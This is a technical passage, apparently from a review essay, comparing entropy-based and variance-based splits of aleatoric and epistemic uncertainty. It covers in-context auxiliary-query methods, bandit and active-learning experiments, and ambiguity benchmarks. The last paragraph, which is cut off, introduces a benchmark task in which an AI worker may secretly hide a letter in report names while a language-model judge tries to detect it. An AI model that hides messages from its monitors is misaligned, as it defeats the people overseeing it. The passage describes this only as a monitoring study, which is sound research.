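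3. For each auxiliary query, fit a Gaussian in the same way and draw several answers from it.
4. Add each answer to the examples in turn, and repeat step 1 for x*. Average the resulting entropies or variances over the answers.
5. Combine the Gaussians from step 4 into one averaged prediction and fit a single Gaussian to it. Discard the query if this Gaussian differs too much from the one in step 1, as measured by KL divergence.
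6. Take the lowest average among the remaining queries, or the total if that is lower. This is the aleatoric estimate, and subtracting it from the total gives the epistemic estimate.

The Gaussian's mean is a trimmed mean, the average of the numbers without the highest and the lowest. Its standard deviation is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the numbers) divided by about 1.35, since a Gaussian's interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations.

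Step 5 tests the martingale property, which requires that imagined answers leave the prediction unchanged on average. If the original prediction has a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 4, and the averaged prediction has a mean of 19 and the same standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125 nats. (The paper's text and its pseudocode give the divergence in opposite directions, but for small changes the two are nearly equal.)

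Jayasekera and colleagues sort the divergences from smallest to largest and set the threshold at a chosen position in that list, so that enough queries remain. A stricter threshold rejects more queries and usually gives a looser bound. Because the threshold is relative, the filter still keeps the least distorting queries when all five distort the prediction badly.

The procedure requires 1,120 generated numbers for a single input, with 20 orders per fit, five auxiliary queries and ten sampled answers to each. But most of these can be generated in parallel, unlike the long continuations used to compute a martingale posterior. The method also doesn't require choosing a family of curves to fit.

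Sampling error is a more serious problem. With 20 Gaussian answers, a standard deviation estimated from the interquartile range has a standard error of about 26%, which corresponds to about 0.26 nats of entropy. The method should recover 0.49 nats at x = −14, which is large enough to detect, but only 0.0034 nats at x = 0.2. Reducing the standard error of one fit to 0.0034 nats would take more than 100,000 answers.

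Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates biases the result downward. If five queries are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.16 standard errors on average. This makes the aleatoric estimate too low and the epistemic estimate too high, which is the opposite of what the theorems guarantee for exact calculations. An input with no epistemic uncertainty would usually still get a positive epistemic estimate.

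### What the Gaussian fit does to the comparison

A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its variance, so once the algorithm has fitted a variance, the entropy version adds no information about the prediction. Let $s_0^2$ be the fitted variance before the auxiliary answer and $s_u^2$ the fitted variance after it. The two epistemic estimates are

$$\text{variance: } s_0^2 - \mathbb{E}_u[s_u^2] \qquad\qquad \text{entropy: } \frac{1}{2}\Big(\ln s_0^2 - \mathbb{E}_u[\ln s_u^2]\Big)$$

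The entropy and variance versions use the same fitted variances, but the entropy version takes logarithms before averaging and subtracting. If $s_u^2$ is the same for every answer, the entropy estimate equals −½ ln(1 − s), where s is the recovered share of the total variance. As with the exact formulas, the two versions can rank inputs differently when some inputs are noisier than others.

For a single input, the entropy and variance versions can also rank queries differently. Suppose the total variance is 6. After one query, the fitted variance is 1 or 9 with equal probability, depending on the answer. After another query, it is always 4.

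| Query | Average variance | Epistemic variance | Average entropy (nats) | Epistemic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 1 or 9 | 5 | 1 | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Always leaves 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.11 | 0.20 |

The variance version would keep the second query, while the entropy version would keep the first. They can disagree like this when the model is unsure about the noise level, because it then treats a surprising answer as evidence of more noise and widens its next prediction. A statistician who knows the noise level would give the next prediction the same width whatever the answer was.

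Summarising every prediction by a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance removes any disagreement about shape. The two investment models from earlier share a mean and a variance, but their mutual information is 0.69 nats because one outcome reveals which model is right. With the Gaussian summary, learning which model is right changes nothing, so the entropy and variance versions of the split both give zero epistemic uncertainty.

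Predictions with separate peaks cause larger errors. Suppose two equally plausible candidates predict 13 and 21, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The interquartile range is 8, which the fit converts to a standard deviation of 5.9, although the true value is 4. With enough answers:

- The variance version reports an epistemic variance of about 35, more than twice the true value of 16.
- The entropy version reports about 4.1 nats, although the true mutual information is 0.69.

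So neither result remains a lower bound. The algorithm also draws its auxiliary answers from the fitted curve, and nearly 40% of them would fall between 14 and 20, where neither candidate has noticeable probability.

If the candidate at 21 has a probability of only 20%, the fit underestimates the spread instead. Both quartiles then fall in the cluster around 13, so the fitted standard deviation is about 0.15 instead of 3.2, and both versions miss almost all of the disagreement.

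Jayasekera and colleagues use the Gaussian fit only for numerical answers, because it makes the entropy and the averaging easy to compute. For labels, they work directly with the model's probabilities, so the two formulas can differ in ways that the regression algorithm rules out.

### When the model copies the added answer

The theorems assume that in-context learning is Bayesian, which the filter can't guarantee, as Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge.

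The split could be wrong if, for example, the model copies answers from its prompt. Suppose the auxiliary query repeats the original input and the model repeats the answer in the prompt. Every prediction after an added answer then has no spread, so both formulas classify all the uncertainty as epistemic, even if the outcome is pure noise. The filter doesn't catch this because the copied predictions, averaged over the sampled answers, have the same distribution as the original prediction, which makes the divergence zero. A model that ignores the added pair also passes the filter, and both formulas then classify all its uncertainty as aleatoric.

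Shifting the query slightly makes exact copying less likely, but a model may still copy the answer from the nearest example.

Jayasekera and colleagues also mention that the method is limited to numbers and small sets of labels. In longer text, two answers can mean the same thing in different words, so a change in word probabilities doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the answer. They leave longer text to future work.

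### An exact epistemic variance from the same answers

For variance, there is a way to avoid the gap without any extra answers. If the model is Bayesian, the covariance between two successive answers to the same query already equals the epistemic variance. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, use this for regression. Their networks make a prediction, receive a sampled answer as an additional input, and predict again. With M sampled answers $u_1,\dots,u_M$, the estimate is

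$$\hat E = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m\,\mu(x^* \mid u_m) - \mu(x^*)^2$$

where $\mu(x^*)$ is the mean of the first prediction and $\mu(x^* \mid u_m)$ is the mean after the network has received $u_m$.

The Gaussian example with v = 1 shows why this recovers more than the auxiliary-query bound. The sampled answer has a variance of 2, and the model moves its mean halfway from the original prediction to the answer. The variance of the updated mean is therefore 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is also the average reduction in variance that the bound measures. The covariance between the answer and the updated mean is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full epistemic variance.

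Foglia and colleagues prove that the covariance is exact if the network is calibrated at predicting pairs, meaning that its predictions match the true frequencies of pairs of outputs among the inputs it can't tell apart. They calibrate it by training on two independent outputs for each input. If the training data instead contain the same output twice, the network learns to copy, and the covariance equals the total variance. A language model reading a prompt hasn't been trained this way, so the covariance is exact only to the extent that the model's in-context predictions are Bayesian. Sampled estimates can be negative, so Foglia and colleagues use the absolute value, which biases the estimate upwards when the true value is near zero.

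*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of training on pairs, for labels and text. It compares the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. Peeking helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. The paper proves that a calibrated model's predictions for pairs determine the mean and covariance of the true probabilities across the inputs it can't distinguish, and vice versa.

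This is enough for the variance formula but not for the entropy formula, because mutual information depends on more than the mean and covariance. Consider two learners who are unsure about the probability of "yes":

| Beliefs about the probability of "yes" | Mean | Epistemic variance | Chance that two answers agree | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or 0.7, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.04 | 58% | 0.082 |
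| 0.5 with probability 84%, 0 or 1 with probability 8% each | 0.5 | 0.04 | 58% | 0.111 |

The learners make identical predictions for any two answers, so no calculation based on a single added answer can give the correct mutual information for both. In this example, their predictions also match for three answers and first differ with four.

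## What have experiments shown about choosing one formula over the other?

The auxiliary-query method works with either formula, but Jayasekera and colleagues used variance for their button game and entropy for their tests on written questions. Their results can show whether the epistemic part is more useful than the total, but not which formula is better, because they didn't compare both on the same task. Three other studies apply both formulas to the same predictions, but none of them uses a language model.

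### Regression with known noise

Jayasekera and colleagues plotted both formulas' results on the 15-pair number task for Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, this task barely distinguishes the formulas. The noise is the same at every input, so the two formulas' exact epistemic terms rank the inputs identically. The algorithm also computes both versions from the same fitted Gaussians.

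Jayasekera and colleagues' heteroscedastic task, with 30 examples in two low-noise clusters and one noisy cluster, could reveal a difference between the entropy and variance formulas. By the Gaussian formula, the same epistemic variance of 0.09 corresponds to a mutual information of 1.15 nats in a low-noise cluster but only 0.01 nats in the noisy one. However, they base their finding that the model distinguishes these regions on plots of a single dataset.

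Jayasekera and colleagues also varied the number of examples in a task with yes-or-no labels, using entropy as the measure. As the examples accumulated, epistemic uncertainty fell at all seven inputs they tested, and fastest near the examples. The aleatoric estimates stayed fairly stable, as they should, but their size is doubtful. They describe the estimates far from the examples as slightly lower than at x = 0, whereas the true noise under the rule that generated the labels drops from 0.66 nats at x = 0 to 0.07 at x = −15. An upper bound on the aleatoric part would produce this kind of error, because it includes some epistemic uncertainty.

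### The button game

In every version of the button game with yes-or-no payouts, the best button pays out 20 percentage points more often than each of the other four, and the player has 200 presses. Jayasekera and colleagues multiplied the variance bonus by a weight α of 2 or 5 and ran each setting ten times. They measured regret, the average payout lost per press by not pressing the best button. Always pressing a worse button gives a regret of 0.2, and pressing at random gives 0.16. Worst-case regret is the average regret over the worst three of the ten runs.

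These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Payout rates (best, others) | α | Worst-case regret: total variance | Worst-case regret: epistemic variance | Mean regret: total variance | Mean regret: epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | 2 | 0.196 | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.087 |
| 60%, 40% | 5 | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| 70%, 50% | 2 | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.035 | 0.068 |
| 70%, 50% | 5 | 0.199 | 0.140 | 0.158 | 0.105 |
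| 80%, 60% | 2 | 0.199 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.050 |
| 80%, 60% | 5 | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.092 |

Across all three language models, epistemic variance had the lower worst-case regret in 16 of 18 settings. In about 70 of 180 runs with total variance, the player never pressed the best button in the second half of the game, but this didn't happen in any run with epistemic variance.

One row of the table contains an error. In the 70% game with α = 2, the three worst runs with total variance had an average regret of 0.198, which would put the mean over all ten runs at 0.059 or more, but the reported mean is 0.035. The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B in this setting have the same mean, median reward and failure rate, but a worst-case regret of 0.088, which is consistent with that mean. The Qwen row may therefore contain numbers from the Llama row. The first section cited this result as a case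 where total variance did better on average, but it is unreliable for Qwen2.5-14B.

Mean regret depends strongly on the payout rates. Epistemic variance had the lower mean regret in one of six settings in the 60% game, four of six in the 70% game and all six in the 80% game. This is because all the buttons in the 60% game have the same payout variance, so total variance doesn't favour the worse ones as it does in the 80% game.

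Total variance also has a more basic flaw here. For a yes-or-no payout with estimated probability q, the player's score for a button is

$$q + \alpha\, q(1-q)$$

The bonus depends only on the estimated payout q, so two buttons with equal estimates get the same bonus even if one has been pressed once and the other a hundred times. The score is highest at q = (1 + α)/(2α), which is 0.75 for α = 2 and 0.6 for α = 5. In the 80% game with α = 5, even a player who knew every payout rate exactly would choose a worse button, because the worse buttons score 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.8 and the best scores 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.6. Total entropy would have the same flaw, since it also depends only on q.

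Mutual information would probably behave differently from epistemic variance, as it does with Gaussian payouts. If a player considers all payout rates equally likely at first and then presses each button 20 times, the epistemic variance is about 0.007 for a button that pays out 80% of the time and 0.010 for one that pays out 60% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.02 nats for both, so it would give them about the same bonus. The published results don't include a player that uses mutual information.

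UCB1, a much older method that uses no language model, is a strong competitor. Its bonus depends on how often the player has pressed each button. UCB1 had lower worst-case regret than epistemic variance in five of six settings for each language model. On mean regret, epistemic variance with a bonus weight of α = 2 beat UCB1 in eight of nine settings, but with α = 5 it lost in seven of nine because the player explored too much. In the 60% game with α = 5, Llama-3.1-8B had a mean regret of 0.153, barely better than pressing at random. The weight therefore matters a great deal, whichever formula is used for the bonus.

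### Unfamiliar questions and abstention

Jayasekera and colleagues used entropy for written questions. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 yes-or-no questions from one dataset, along with the answers, then asked it 120 more, half from the same dataset and half from another. The datasets were BoolQA (reading comprehension), HotpotQA (multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). The score is the probability that a question from the new dataset gets a higher uncertainty than one from the original dataset, so guessing gives 0.5.

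Epistemic uncertainty beat total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but five of the twelve scores were below 0.5. One reason could be that some datasets are easier for the model whatever the prompt contains. If HotpotQA is easy, its questions will get low uncertainty even when they are unfamiliar. Each pair of datasets appears in both directions, so averaging the two directions largely cancels such a difference in difficulty:

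| Datasets | Total: each direction | Total: average | Epistemic: each direction | Epistemic: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA and HotpotQA | 0.355, 0.712 | 0.53 | 0.600, 0.780 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA and PubMedQA | 0.754, 0.382 | 0.57 | 0.775, 0.483 | 0.63 |
| BoolQA and PubMedQA | 0.570, 0.679 | 0.62 | 0.395, 0.471 | 0.43 |

Epistemic uncertainty does better on two pairs and much worse on the third, where it is higher for familiar questions than for unfamiliar ones in both directions. Over all six pairings, both measures average about 0.58. With 60 questions of each kind, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap like that between 0.775 and 0.754 means little. The evidence that the split helps with this task is weak. Jayasekera and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five different sets of examples, in which the epistemic part did better than the total in only two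 of six pairings.

The abstention test from the first section, which also used entropy, had a second half of 60 questions about whether an action is morally wrong. The model answered 68.3% of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 70.4% when it skipped the tenth of the questions with the highest total uncertainty, and to 72.2% when it skipped the tenth with the highest aleatoric uncertainty. These two results differ by one answer, as they did on the computer-science questions. Over both halves, twelve answers were rejected under each measure. Ten of them were wrong using aleatoric uncertainty, and eight using total uncertainty. Random rejection would remove about three wrong answers, so both measures help find errors, but the test is too small to rank them.

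### Choosing data when outcomes have several peaks

Guilhoto and colleagues compared the two formulas in active learning. They trained ensembles of eight networks. Each network predicts a weighted mixture of bell curves, so its prediction can have several peaks. They started each run with 100 labelled inputs and added more from a pool of 50,000, selecting them by epistemic variance in one version and by a lower bound on mutual information in another.

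The most informative of the three tasks simulates five particles in a row. Each particle sits in one of two valleys, near −1 or +1, and random kicks can push it over the hill between them. The inputs are the starting positions and the strengths of the kicks and of the coupling between neighbours. The outputs are the five positions at four later times. Weak kicks leave each particle in its valley, but with stronger kicks it can end up in either. Two networks may then predict the same mean position but disagree about how likely the particle is to be in each valley.

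The table gives the log loss on unseen inputs, averaged over five runs, where lower is better. "Top" means the ensemble took the inputs with the highest scores. "Lottery" means it drew them at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$.

| Task | Random choice | Variance, top | Mutual information, top | Variance, lottery | Mutual information, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial mixture, 16 outputs | 39.7 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
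| Particles, 20 outputs | 518 | 122 | 71 | 457 | 553 |
| Simulated alloys, 1 output | 2.21 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 2.11 |

When the ensemble takes the top scores, mutual information outperforms variance on all three tasks. Its lead is large for the particles and small for the alloys (less than two standard errors). With the lottery, variance does better on all three.

Units probably explain much of this reversal. With eight networks, mutual information always lies between zero and ln 8, so a lottery based on it can make no input more than eight times as likely to be chosen as another, and the choice is close to random. Variance has no such limit. In the artificial mixture, the peaks are typically more than 50 units apart, so variances can differ by hundreds and the lottery almost always picks the top scores. The particles mostly stay near −1 and +1, so their variances are much smaller, and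 selecting by variance also does poorly under the lottery. Measuring the positions in smaller units would change the variance lottery without changing the particles. Guilhoto and colleagues attribute the poor lottery results to a temperature setting that spreads the choices too widely.

The lower bound can also be too loose to indicate the size of the mutual information. In the simplest case, where every network predicts a single Gaussian of the same shape and the networks either all agree or are far apart, the bound is about 0.15 nats per output below the true value. With 20 outputs the gap is 3.1 nats, which exceeds the largest possible mutual information, ln 8 ≈ 2.1. The bound is then always negative, though it can still rank inputs well.

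Two features of the study favour mutual information. Guilhoto and colleagues chose tasks with several peaks, where epistemic variance fails to capture some disagreements, and they scored the results by log loss, the penalty on which the entropy formula is based. Scoring by squared error might have produced a different winner. Core-Set, which ignores uncertainty and spreads its choices evenly over the inputs, did about as well as mutual information on the mixture and the alloys (30.6 and 1.99), but much worse on the particles (304).

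### Ratings

People often ask language models for ratings, such as a grade from 1 to 5 for an essay. Ratings are ordered, so a prediction split evenly between 1 and 5 is worse than one split evenly between 3 and 4, although both have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Haas and Hüllermeier tested both formulas on 23 datasets with ordered labels, using ensembles of ten models built from decision trees.

They also introduced ordinal variance, a compromise between entropy and ordinary variance. For a five-point scale, they turn the rating into four yes-or-no questions (is it above 1, above 2, above 3, above 4?) and add up the variances of the answers. An even split between 3 and 4 leaves only one answer uncertain and gives 0.25, while an even split between 1 and 5 leaves all four uncertain and gives 1. The ordinary variances are 0.25 and 4. Ordinal variance therefore grows in proportion to the distance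 between the ratings, while ordinary variance grows with its square. The four answers can also be scored by entropy instead of variance.

Haas and Hüllermeier tested the measures by simulating handing the most uncertain predictions to an expert and tracking how fast the remaining errors fell. They summarized the result as a ratio, which is 1 if the measure picks out the worst predictions perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. They computed this ratio for the share of wrong labels and for the mean absolute error, which is the average number of steps between the predicted and correct labels.

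Their results give the following counts for ordinary variance against ordinary entropy:

| Part of the uncertainty | Type of error | Variance better | Entropy better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Wrong label | 9 datasets | 13 | 1 |
| Total | Absolute error | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Epistemic | Wrong label | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Epistemic | Absolute error | 18 | 5 | 0 |

For total uncertainty, the better formula depends on whether the size of an error matters. On a dataset about women's choice of contraceptive method, for example, entropy has the higher ratio for wrong labels (0.36, against 0.25 for variance), but variance has the higher ratio for absolute error (0.30, against 0.22 for entropy). For the epistemic part, variance does better on both types of error. Most gaps on single datasets are smaller than the variation between repeated tests on the same data, so counts across datasets are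 more informative than any one dataset.

The full comparison suggests that accounting for the distance between labels matters more than the choice between entropy and variance. With all three kinds of uncertainty combined, ordinary variance, ordinal variance and ordinal entropy did significantly better on absolute error than label-wise variance, ordinary entropy and label-wise entropy, which ignore the order of the labels. When the test counted wrong labels instead, none of the six measures differed significantly from the others. Ordinal variance had the best overall record, and still did when Haas and Hüllermeier repeated the test with two other tree-building programs.

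Entropy did better at detecting inputs from an unrelated dataset. This is plausible, because the distance between possible answers has little to do with whether an input is strange. But the advantage may not carry over to other models, since Sale and colleagues found mutual information and label-wise variance almost equally good at detecting unfamiliar images.

### More examples or another measurement

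In *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) found no great difference between the entropy formula and label-wise variance when they used the split to decide what to do about an unreliable prediction. If the epistemic part is at least as large as the aleatoric part, their system collects more training examples. Otherwise, it takes another kind of measurement of the same case, such as a blood test for a patient or a DNA sequence for an insect. They tested both formulas with three types of classifier on data about wines, insects and hospital patients.

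The design limited how much the choice of formula could matter. A separate method determines whether a prediction is reliable, so the formula affects only the remedy for an unreliable one. For the insect and patient data, the researchers also added randomly chosen training examples, so the formula could not affect which examples the classifiers learned from.

The two formulas also rarely lead to different remedies. Suppose two equally weighted models give "yes" probabilities of p and 1 − p. The system would collect more examples when p is below about 0.146 under the variance formula and below about 0.110 under the entropy formula, so the remedies differ only when p is between those values. At 13% and 87%, for example, the epistemic and aleatoric variances are 0.137 and 0.113, so the system would collect more examples. Under the entropy formula, the corresponding parts are 0.31 and 0.39 nats,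 so it would take another measurement instead.

The second remedy can work because uncertainty that looks like noise given one set of measurements can shrink once a better measurement is available. In the patient data, a classifier detected 2% of *E. coli* infections with only basic records and laboratory tests, but 40% with the results of microbial cultures.

### A direct test for language models

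A test of the two formulas on a language model's numerical predictions could use the number task with three kinds of noise: the same everywhere, different between regions, and two-peaked. The model would see a few labeled examples and a list of unlabeled inputs. In each of ten rounds, the experimenter would use the formula being tested to choose an input from the list, then add that input and its true output to the prompt.

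Both formulas should use the same sampled answers, so that differences in sampling aren't mistaken for differences between the formulas. The experiment should compute mutual information from token probabilities and correct the epistemic variance for leftover noise. Fitting a Gaussian first would hide the disagreements about shape that the test is meant to detect. Because the rule behind the examples is known, a statistician's exact values could be used to check whether a poor choice came from the formula or from the estimate.

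The test should report both squared error and log loss, because each formula can do better on the measure that matches it. Of the earlier inputs P (E = 1, A = 1) and Q (E = 4, A = 16), Q has the higher epistemic variance, and observing it once reduces the expected squared error more. P has the higher mutual information, and observing it once reduces the expected log loss more, by 0.14 nats against 0.02. Selecting by epistemic variance doesn't always give the largest reduction in squared error, so the test should include a third method that selects by that reduction directly, using E²/(A + E).

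With 40 possible inputs, ten prompts for each and 16 answers per prompt, a round needs 6,400 answers and 57,600 probability calculations. This takes only about half an hour at the speeds that Requeima and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B. Running random choice and total variance alongside the formulas would show whether either split is worth the effort.

### Which formula for which task?

The button game results support using the epistemic part instead of the total for exploration, but they don't show whether variance or mutual information makes the better bonus. When payouts are in money, the square root of the epistemic variance is safer than the variance because it has the same unit as the payout. Switching from euros to cents multiplies payouts by 100 but variances by 10,000, so a weight that worked in euros would make the player explore far too much.

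When choosing which data to collect, mutual information is the better score if the whole predictive distribution will be used, the outcome's distribution may have several peaks, and the model can represent them. If only a single-number prediction is needed, the expected reduction in squared error fits the goal better than either epistemic term. In both cases, picking the highest-scoring candidates is safer than sampling them at random with probabilities based on their scores, unless the experimenter adjusts the sampling to the scale of the scores.

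Total uncertainty is the natural starting point for deciding when a model should abstain, because noise and ignorance both cause errors. If the model's probabilities are right, total variance equals the expected squared error of its mean prediction. Variance therefore suits doses, prices and other answers where large errors are especially harmful, and ordinal variance suits ratings. Entropy is reasonable when every wrong answer is equally bad. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty becomes useful after the model has declined to answer, when someone has to choose between collecting more examples and improving the measurement.

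Error bars need variance because its square root, the standard deviation, has the same units as the predicted quantity, while entropy is measured in nats. This follows from the units, not from any of the experiments. In the number task at x = −14, the statistician's noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the uncertainty about the line has one of 3.9, which combine to 4.4. A plot can show the 3.9 as an inner band and the 4.4 as an outer one. But if the prediction is half on 13 and half on 21, a bar at 17 ± 4 is centred on a value to which the prediction gives no probability, and a plot of the two peaks represents the prediction more accurately.

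## Does either formula really separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Both formulas rely on the posterior. If the posterior is wrong, or if noise and ignorance aren't distinct, switching from entropy to variance won't help separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### The aleatoric term is a belief about noise

Suppose a coin has heads on both sides, so its tosses contain no noise. A statistician who doesn't know this considers every bias equally plausible and starts tossing:

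| Heads so far | Total entropy (nats) | Aleatoric entropy (nats) | Total variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.252 | 0.076 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.0097 | 0.0096 |

After ten heads, the entropy formula counts 88% of the uncertainty as aleatoric and the variance formula counts 92%, although further tosses would remove all of the uncertainty. The variance formula's share depends only on the number of tosses, so any ten results would give 92%.

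*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in general for the entropy formula. The irreducible uncertainty is what would remain after unlimited data. The aleatoric term only estimates it from current beliefs, and the estimate can be very inaccurate when data are scarce. Mutual information can be just as inaccurate as an estimate of how far the entropy will eventually fall. After ten heads, the mutual information is 0.035 nats, but the entropy will fall by 0.287 nats.

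The estimate was right on average for Wimmer and colleagues' learner who knew nothing, but this holds only if the prior is right and the model can represent the truth. Suppose outputs follow y = x² with a noise variance of 0.01, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line. With unlimited data, the best line is flat and the estimated noise variance is about 0.099, about ten times the real one. Both epistemic terms are zero because no uncertainty remains about which line fits best.

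Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision to be made. The loss function for that decision determines the measure of uncertainty, which is variance for squared error and entropy for log loss, as in the penalty argument. They then specify how new data will be gathered and how the model will learn from them. The reducible uncertainty is the expected fall in uncertainty after some number of new observations. This definition doesn't need a θ, so it also covers in-context learning.

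In the number task, the statistician's total variance at x = −14 is 19.2. Adding 15 examples spread like the original ones would reduce it to about 11.6, while adding 15 at x = −14 would reduce it to about 4.3. So the reducible amount depends on which examples we can get, and neither formula takes this into account.

The proposal still depends on beliefs, because the future data aren't available and the model has to simulate them, as the auxiliary-query method does for a single observation.

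In the image tasks and other setups that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy estimated the long-run fall in entropy better than mutual information did, yet choosing data by mutual information in active learning gave better models. They suggest that mutual information tracks the short-run gain in knowledge about the parameters, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time. A score can therefore be useful for choosing data even if it measures epistemic uncertainty badly.

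### The two parts often rise and fall together

If a formula separates noise from ignorance, its two terms should not rank inputs almost identically. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked this for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Twelve of the methods they tested produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formula applies to them. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On the smaller CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven.

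Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45 by comparing the models' epistemic uncertainty with how much human annotators disagreed. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a score from a detector built to recognise unfamiliar images and a score from an ordinary classifier.

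However, even an exact calculation can produce a high correlation between the two parts. If a statistician tosses each of many coins ten times and estimates the probability of heads as $\bar p$, the aleatoric variance is 12/13 of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ and the epistemic variance is 1/13 of it. The two parts rank the coins identically, although the posterior is correct. With labels, a confident prediction has little total uncertainty, so the parts tend to shrink together. The limit of 0.45 may also be too low, since many images have identical annotator disagreement, and such ties lower a rank correlation.

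A stronger objection is that the two estimates were nearly interchangeable in practice. The ICLR blog post reports that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates in this benchmark were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, and also at predicting human disagreement.

In regression, the two parts aren't linked in this way, because a Gaussian's mean and variance can change independently. In Jayasekera and colleagues' number task, the aleatoric estimate stayed nearly flat while the epistemic one grew. But the blog post also quotes Valdenegro-Toro and Mori's finding that aleatoric estimates are unreliable far from the training data, particularly in regression.

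### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of language models use questions with one right answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and any spread in the model's answers must come from ignorance. For *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025), Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues built a test from about 3,000 questions, most with several right answers, taken from two existing collections, MAQA and AmbigQA. They estimated how probable each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions it with the question's key words. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

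They defined the true epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)$, where p* is the distribution from Wikipedia and p is the model's. An estimator's score is the probability that, of two questions, the one it rates as more uncertain also has the larger divergence. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover six versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5:

| Estimator | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
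|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of 30 sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Change in the answer after a suggested answer is added to the prompt | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |

The last row is relevant to the auxiliary-query method, which also adds an answer to the prompt but measures the effect differently. For the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance. The entropy score improved with model size on TriviaQA but worsened on MAQA, where it fell from 0.69 for the smallest Gemma 3 model in the comparison to 0.52 for the largest. Tomov and colleagues explain that small models produce scattered answers when they lack the relevant knowledge, so their entropy still indicates that lack.

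Their theoretical explanation starts with questions that have a single right answer, where the divergence is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model gives no answer more than 50%, the divergence must be at least 0.69 nats, so high entropy guarantees a large error. When a question has several right answers, high entropy no longer guarantees this. For any prediction p, the true distribution might equal p, making the error zero, or it might put all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under p. No calculation from p alone can distinguish these cases.

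An ensemble doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle, and each is certain of a different one. Their mutual information is ln 3, the maximum, but if the three answers really are equally probable, the models' average prediction is exactly right. Label-wise epistemic variance is also at its maximum, so the example counts equally against variance, a measure Tomov and colleagues didn't test.

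The example compares an expectation with a single result, so it is a weaker objection than it seems. Mutual information is the average divergence of the candidates from their averaged prediction. If the true distributions behaved like draws from the posterior, the average error would equal the mutual information, even though the error on some questions would be zero. An ensemble estimate could therefore be useful in theory, but the scores near 0.5 show that this ensemble's estimate isn't, perhaps because three models trained on similar text approximate a posterior poorly.

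The benchmark's measure of error is also debatable. A model that always answers "heat" answers the fire question correctly, but it gets a large error because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues gave missing answers a probability of 0.01, which makes the error about 1.9 nats. A probability of 0.001 would make it 3.4. They did check the Wikipedia counts against two other text collections and got similar scores.

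A later test supports this. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every uncertainty method it tested did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Given an ambiguous question, the models usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently instead of asking what the user meant.

### Irreducible given what information?

Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part of the total. But whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what we are allowed to change.

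For example, more data will never remove the error of a straight line fitted to y = x², so the error counts as aleatoric if the model class is fixed, but it counts as epistemic if we can switch to a curve. The blog post finds both definitions in the literature.

The blog post's example for language models is a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. At any point in the conversation, some uncertainty looks aleatoric because the chatbot can't remove it with the information it has so far. But the same uncertainty also looks epistemic, because the next question might remove it. The post cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only communicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

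Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, make this dependence measurable. In one of their simulated tasks, an AI worker files reports under names that contain 16 random-looking letters, and a language model has to judge whether the worker deliberately inserted a secret letter at a certain position. An accidental match is possible, so even a perfect judge can be wrong. The researchers control how much the judge knows about the secret letter:

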